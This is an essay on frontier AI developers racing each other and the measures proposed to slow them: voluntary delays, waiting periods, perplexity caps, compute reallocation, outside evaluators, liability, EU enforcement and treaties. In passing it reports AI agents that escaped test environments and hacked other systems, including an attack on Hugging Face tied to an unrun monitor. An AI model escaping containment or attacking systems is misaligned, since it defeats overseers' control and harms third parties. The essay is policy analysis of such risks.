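The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Suppose that if a careful company stays out of the race, a careless one wins, and its system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it wins half the time and its system carries a 10% risk, so the overall risk falls to 15%. But its entry also makes both companies hurry. If the extra haste adds 6 percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk becomes 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The argument for joining, like the case for racing, rests on the mistaken assumption that the rival's behaviour is fixed.

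Nobody knows how much Anthropic has sped up the race. When it began, it could hope to study powerful models without pushing others to build better ones. By November 2026, it was setting records on Epoch AI's index and had more than $81 billion in new funding. Its rivals must now hurry to keep up as a result.

In a passage quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay, Anthropic has said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. This could be true even if founding Anthropic was a mistake, because the other companies would keep what they had learned and the money they had raised if it left. The argument is better support for staying in the race than for leading it. A company in second place can still do safety research on powerful models and give the leader less reason to hurry.

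The fifth premise concerns ethics. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. Williams objected to the idea that George should accept simply because the outcome would be better, since it also matters to George what he himself would be doing. In ordinary life we rarely accept the excuse that someone else would have done it, as when a getaway driver points out that the gang had another driver available.

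The excuse that someone worse would do the work anyway is in one way stronger for George than for an AI developer. The laboratory has only one vacancy, so George keeps the zealot out by taking it. A new AI company doesn't displace anyone, so more zealous developers keep working.

### Responsibility without a single culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked who is responsible when harm comes from many people acting within accepted rules. Her example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a property developer has bought the building. Flats near her job are too expensive. She finds one she can just afford, but she doesn't have the three months' rent the landlord wants as a deposit, so she faces homelessness. The landlords, agents and employers have broken no law, and most of them have treated her decently.

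Young argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, fails here. Under that model, people are responsible only if their wrongful acts caused the harm. She proposes that everyone who contributes to an unjust structure through their ordinary actions shares a responsibility to change it, though this does not make each of them guilty. The responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

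The duty is heavier for some people than for others. Young suggests asking how much power a person has over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that could act together. The head of a frontier developer has unusual power over the structure and benefits greatly from it. Employees have less power, but their joint letter shows that they can organise across rival companies. On this view, when a chief executive says "the race leaves me no choice", we can still ask what they have done to change the race, because they are one of the few people who can do much about it.

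Young kept the liability model for people who do specific wrongs. OpenAI's failure to run its monitor during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face was a decision or an oversight by identifiable people, and a court can examine it whether or not the whole industry was in a hurry. Shared responsibility fits the overall pace of AI development better, but the comparison with housing is imperfect. Thousands of landlords and employers shaped Sandy's situation, while only a handful of companies set the pace at the frontier, so it is easier to say what each one contributed.

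Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that Young lets people off too lightly. She argued that if someone has a duty to help change a structure and does nothing for years, we should eventually blame them for the years they wasted. Amodei asked the US Senate to regulate AI in July 2023. Under Nussbaum's standard, we should judge him and the other leaders by how hard they have worked for binding rules since then, and whether they have supported any that would slow their own companies.

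## What would change the incentives, and what has been tried?

In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of the AI companies proposed several binding rules and took some voluntary steps. Developers hurry partly because speed helps them win and others bear some of the danger, and partly because they expect their rivals to hurry. A measure can act on any of these causes or forbid going fast, and whether it would help depends on which of these it does.

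### Making care a way to win

Amodei's longest-standing answer is what he calls a "race to the top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it because they would lose something if they didn't. He expects this to work because other companies can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, good researchers prefer a responsible employer, and published analyses of risk help the public judge the whole industry. He stresses that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

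His evidence is how other companies reacted when recruits turned down their job offers to join Anthropic, and he reports sometimes seeing a similar effect with customers and the press. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects it partly rests on a misunderstanding. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

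Rivals will copy a practice only if they gain more from it than they lose. If a practice takes up 2% of researchers' time but attracts enough talent to raise output by 3%, every company should adopt it. Hardly any recruiting advantage could make up for a year-long pause. This fits what has happened so far, since written safety policies spread quickly through the industry while Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

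Amodei raises the main objection himself. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". As with the decision to join the race at all, the good example has to remove more danger than the extra speed adds, and nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Mowshowitz also argues that drawing rivals into both races is a bad trade if the "top" isn't safe enough.

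### One company slows down

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

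In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress implies that the six-week pause in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers that estimate slightly too low.

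Both could be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's customers may get the next model six weeks late, a delay nearly as long as a typical lead on Epoch AI's index. But the company's research continues during the delay, so when training starts in January, it will use better methods and make up most of the lost progress.

Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. The table shows two analyses' estimates of the delay such a wait would cause if it applied throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development.

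| Waiting period | Until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

A waiting period can delay ASI by more than its own length because each new generation of models has to wait again. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the extra delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In September, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these measures would not provide that much time.

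A voluntary delay can also change what rivals expect. In an assurance game, each developer needs a reason to believe the other will be careful, and a delay that costs money is a better reason than an essay. A delay that costs little gives less reassurance. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punish a company for a delay of this size. They might react differently to a delay of a year.

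OpenAI has also slowed down on its own, pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. It says it did so "at a real competitive cost", and now argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind.

### Agreements between companies

Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

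Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of rival AI developers welcomed the plan, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it profits from a race no matter who wins.

OpenAI's position has changed. In June it argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check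 it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

They did suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, its loss is the average of −ln(p) over many words, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A lower score is better, so the limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

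The measure is a single number that is hard to dispute, but it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that in OpenAI's own figures GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a far less capable model released almost three years earlier. A floor set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models.

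Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

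To take an extreme example, a company could game the limit by building a superb model that never uses the letter "z". The model would give every word containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch this trick, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect subtler ones. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if someone broke or relaxed the limit. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged whether companies had complied.

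Limiting the research itself would avoid some of these problems. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that no company spend more than 15% of its computing power on making AI more capable, compared with a starting share of 64% in the paper's illustration. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, far longer than a 60-day wait. A company could recover part of the cost by using the freed chips to serve customers, which makes the cap easier to accept than a shutdown. But a company that cheated could switch those chips back to research within days.

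### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing not to compete, and a promise to develop products more slowly can look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

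Six days after the September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for an AI slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers would have to show an actual agreement, since American courts do not treat similar statements or conduct as proof of one.

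An agreement between AI companies might violate US antitrust law even if it were well intentioned. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, much the same argument that AI companies make about competing on speed. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the engineers could not substitute their own view.

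This strictness has a good reason. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control devices. Under the alleged agreement, no company would gain an advantage by fitting the devices first, so none would be under pressure to follow. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. If AI companies were allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models, they could likewise agree not to outdo each other on an expensive safeguard.

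Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish low-risk cooperation, such as sharing a test for dangerous behaviour, from an agreement on release dates. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, because US courts protect joint petitions to the government. Legal risk is therefore a real obstacle to a private agreement between companies, but a poor reason for them not to support legislation.

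### Letting outsiders check

An agreement is of little use if the parties can't tell whether the others are keeping it. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators from independent organisations in each company, with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with such evaluators. It plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

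In some of the race models, rivals race harder once they know each other's capabilities. An evaluator with full access to a company can avoid this by publishing only a verdict on whether the company has kept its promises.

In practice, it is hard to separate evidence about risk from information that would help competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators had a high level of access and could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers make faster progress. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. They would rely less on that judgement if evaluators from several organisations saw the same evidence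 and reached the same verdict.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers but can still fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. A Federal Reserve review found that the supervisors had been slow to see how serious the problems were, and too slow to make the bank fix the problems they did see. AI evaluators who work inside a company by invitation have no legal powers, which is their main weakness, and they may hesitate to publish a finding that could end the invitation.

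The White House has endorsed outside checks, but only voluntary ones. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its four layers of oversight include internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signers called the accord "morally binding" (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*), but it creates no legal duties.

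The accord does little to change the incentives, because a company that audits itself thoroughly still loses time to one that audits itself carelessly. Its value may be that it leads to common standards or binding rules. Altman presented OpenAI's perplexity figures as a contribution to the standards the signers had promised, and the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

### Making developers pay for harm

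Liability addresses the externality. A developer that must compensate everyone it harms has a financial reason to treat their losses as its own.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in the 1980s when legal liability gives developers enough reason to take precautions. Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of an accident by r, the accident would do harm H, the developer has assets A, and a court would hold the developer responsible with probability q. The precaution is worth r × H to society. To the developer, it is worth r × q × H, or r × q × A if the harm exceeds its assets. The two values are equal only if the developer is sure to be held responsible and can afford to pay for all the harm.

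Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $1.5 billion and cuts the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $2 billion to society. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so the precaution would save it at most $1 billion in expected damages, and it would skip the precaution. If courts would hold it responsible only half of the time, it would save at most $500 million. It would save nothing in damages by preventing a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

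In a 2024 paper on liability for AI catastrophes, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay in advance for a disaster that could bankrupt it. But a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and experts disagree widely about that.

Amodei wants to keep the ordinary rule of negligence, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He also says obeying safety regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on each point.

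Negligence law has a weakness in a race, because courts ask whether a company took reasonable care in building its model and seldom whether it should have built the model so soon. The standard of care could also slip if the whole industry hurries, since judges look at what other companies do. But judges don't have to accept common practice as reasonable. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, ruled that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

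Even under perfect liability, developers would still compete for the prize, and in Gan's model that competition alone is enough to keep the danger well above the level a common rule would achieve.

### Rules that bind every developer

The European Union has gone furthest among the governments that could bind every developer at once. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). These powers apply to any company that sells in the EU, so a careful European developer is not at a disadvantage there against a careless American or Chinese one.

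A fine of this size may not deter a company in a close race. A company with revenue of $60 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.8 billion. If cutting corners gave it an extra 1% chance of gaining $500 billion in value, the expected gain would be $5 billion. Losing access to European customers would hurt the company much more, but it would also hurt those customers, so the Commission may be reluctant to impose that penalty.

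The law may soon face its first serious challenge. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps this month, over AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can police the models that companies sell but not those they keep in-house, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

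In the United States, laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to be open about their safety procedures, but no federal law requires them to meet a safety standard. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed such a law, based on aircraft regulation. Independent testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. His November essay also called for risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, embedded evaluators in every frontier company, the waiting period described above, and a power to stop training as well as release.

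Anthropic has asked for less in private. It circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft leaked six weeks before the November essay, so the company may have changed its position.

The government can already halt the sale of AI models without such a law. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. But companies can't plan around this power because it has no settled rules. Amodei wants a defined procedure and protection against political favouritism, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives other developers reason to want the same.

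Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a company to check its own safety. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing was under great pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and that its employees' role in certification gave them a conflict of interest. If AI companies choose and pay their own testers, those testers could come under the same competitive pressure they are supposed to resist.

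Lifland supports mandatory testing and a power to block models, but he thinks it is currently too hard to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. He would rather limit the computing power used for AI research, because an auditor can count chips more reliably than a regulator can assess an unfamiliar danger.

### Fewer developers, or a smaller prize

If competition causes the danger, having fewer competitors should reduce it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. The promise might take effect when such a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. OpenAI has kept competing and is now one of the strongest developers in the field.

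A government could merge the leading companies into one public project. Its managers would have no domestic rival to beat and no share price to protect, and they could share safety research without worrying about antitrust law. But the project would still compete with other countries, and might alarm them more than a group of private companies does.

The main objection to a single project is the power it would hold. Amodei warns that AI could let a small group take control of a state. An automated army might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Anthropic and OpenAI both have an obvious interest in remaining independent, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. When there are several developers, a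 customer or official who distrusts one can turn to another, and the developers can expose each other's mistakes. A monopoly would also be careful only to the extent that it feared the harm.

Developers would have less reason to race if winning were worth less. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, when it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the caps when it restructured in 2025. Sam Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. A company that limits its profits has a harder time raising money than rivals that don't, so a cap probably has to apply to every company to last.

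### Agreements between countries

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need China's cooperation to slow down for that long. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, but go no faster than it needed to stay ahead.

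So far the two governments have taken a much smaller step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced measures to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't make racing less attractive. It also works only if the country whose system has escaped is willing to admit it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

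Amodei wants to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The restrictions preserve the American lead, which gives the United States more time to be careful. But Chinese leaders could reasonably see the restrictions as an attempt to win, which would give them less reason to trust an offer to slow down together.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a treaty can change the incentives of countries that might prefer to stay out. It required its members to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it banned them from buying those chemicals from non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade rules were decisive. In his account, once enough countries had joined, any country outside would lose more in trade than it gained by continuing to produce the chemicals. This changed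 a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. A fund for poorer countries helped persuade China and India to join in the early 1990s.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by allowing sales of advanced chips only to countries that accept its limits, since very few companies can make them. But the ozone problem was easier to solve. Industry had substitutes for the chemicals at a tolerable price, while there is no substitute for the most capable AI. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, a delay that would be far too long for AI. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

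The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer parallel to the rivalry between the United States and China, because it bound two enemies. Each feared that the other would build a missile shield and then feel safe enough to strike first, and each would have responded to a shield by building more missiles. The treaty therefore limited each side to two small defensive sites, which they soon reduced to one. Each side monitored the other by satellite, which could spot large radars years before they were ready to operate. American satellites found an illegal radar in Siberia in 1983, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and demolished the radar.

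Satellites can find a large data centre, just as they could find the missile defence sites limited by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they can't show whether the centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside or rely on devices attached to the chips. The treaty was also easier to accept because missile defences didn't work very well. The United States finished its one permitted site in 1975 and closed it within months. It later came to value such defences more, and in 2002 it left the treaty after giving six months' notice. An AI agreement would ask countries to hold back from something they already value highly, so they would be tempted from the start to leave.

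### The measures compared

The table covers the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it changes | Does it bind anyone now? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the top | Makes some safety work pay for itself | No | Rivals copy only cheap practices, and the leader speeds up the field |
| Delay by one company | One developer's pace, and perhaps what rivals expect | No, Anthropic can end its delay when it likes | Research continues, or rivals use the time to catch up |
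| Limits agreed by companies | The pace of everyone who joins | No, OpenAI has only proposed them | Companies game the measure, someone stays out, or a court finds the agreement illegal |
| Embedded evaluators | What rivals and the public can know | Only companies that have volunteered | Evaluators see a problem but can't make the company fix it |
| White House accord | Companies' internal checks | Morally but not legally | Companies audit themselves leniently |
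| Liability | Who pays for harm | Yes, under existing law | The harm exceeds the company's assets, or no one can prove the cause |
| EU AI Act | The cost of selling an unsafe model in Europe | Yes | Fines are too small, or the research exemption covers internal testing |
| US federal safety standard | Which models any American company may train or release | No, but some state laws require transparency | Congress doesn't act, or testers depend on the companies |
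| Fewer developers or a public project | The number of competitors | No | One group gains too much power, and the race between states continues |
| Limits on profit | The value of winning | No, OpenAI has removed its caps | Investors prefer companies without a limit |
| US–China hotline | The chance that an accident leads to a conflict | Neither side has to slow down | The country responsible stays silent |
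| Treaty on the pace of AI | What each state expects of the other, and the cost of staying out | No, none exists | A state cheats without being caught, or leaves when AI becomes more valuable |
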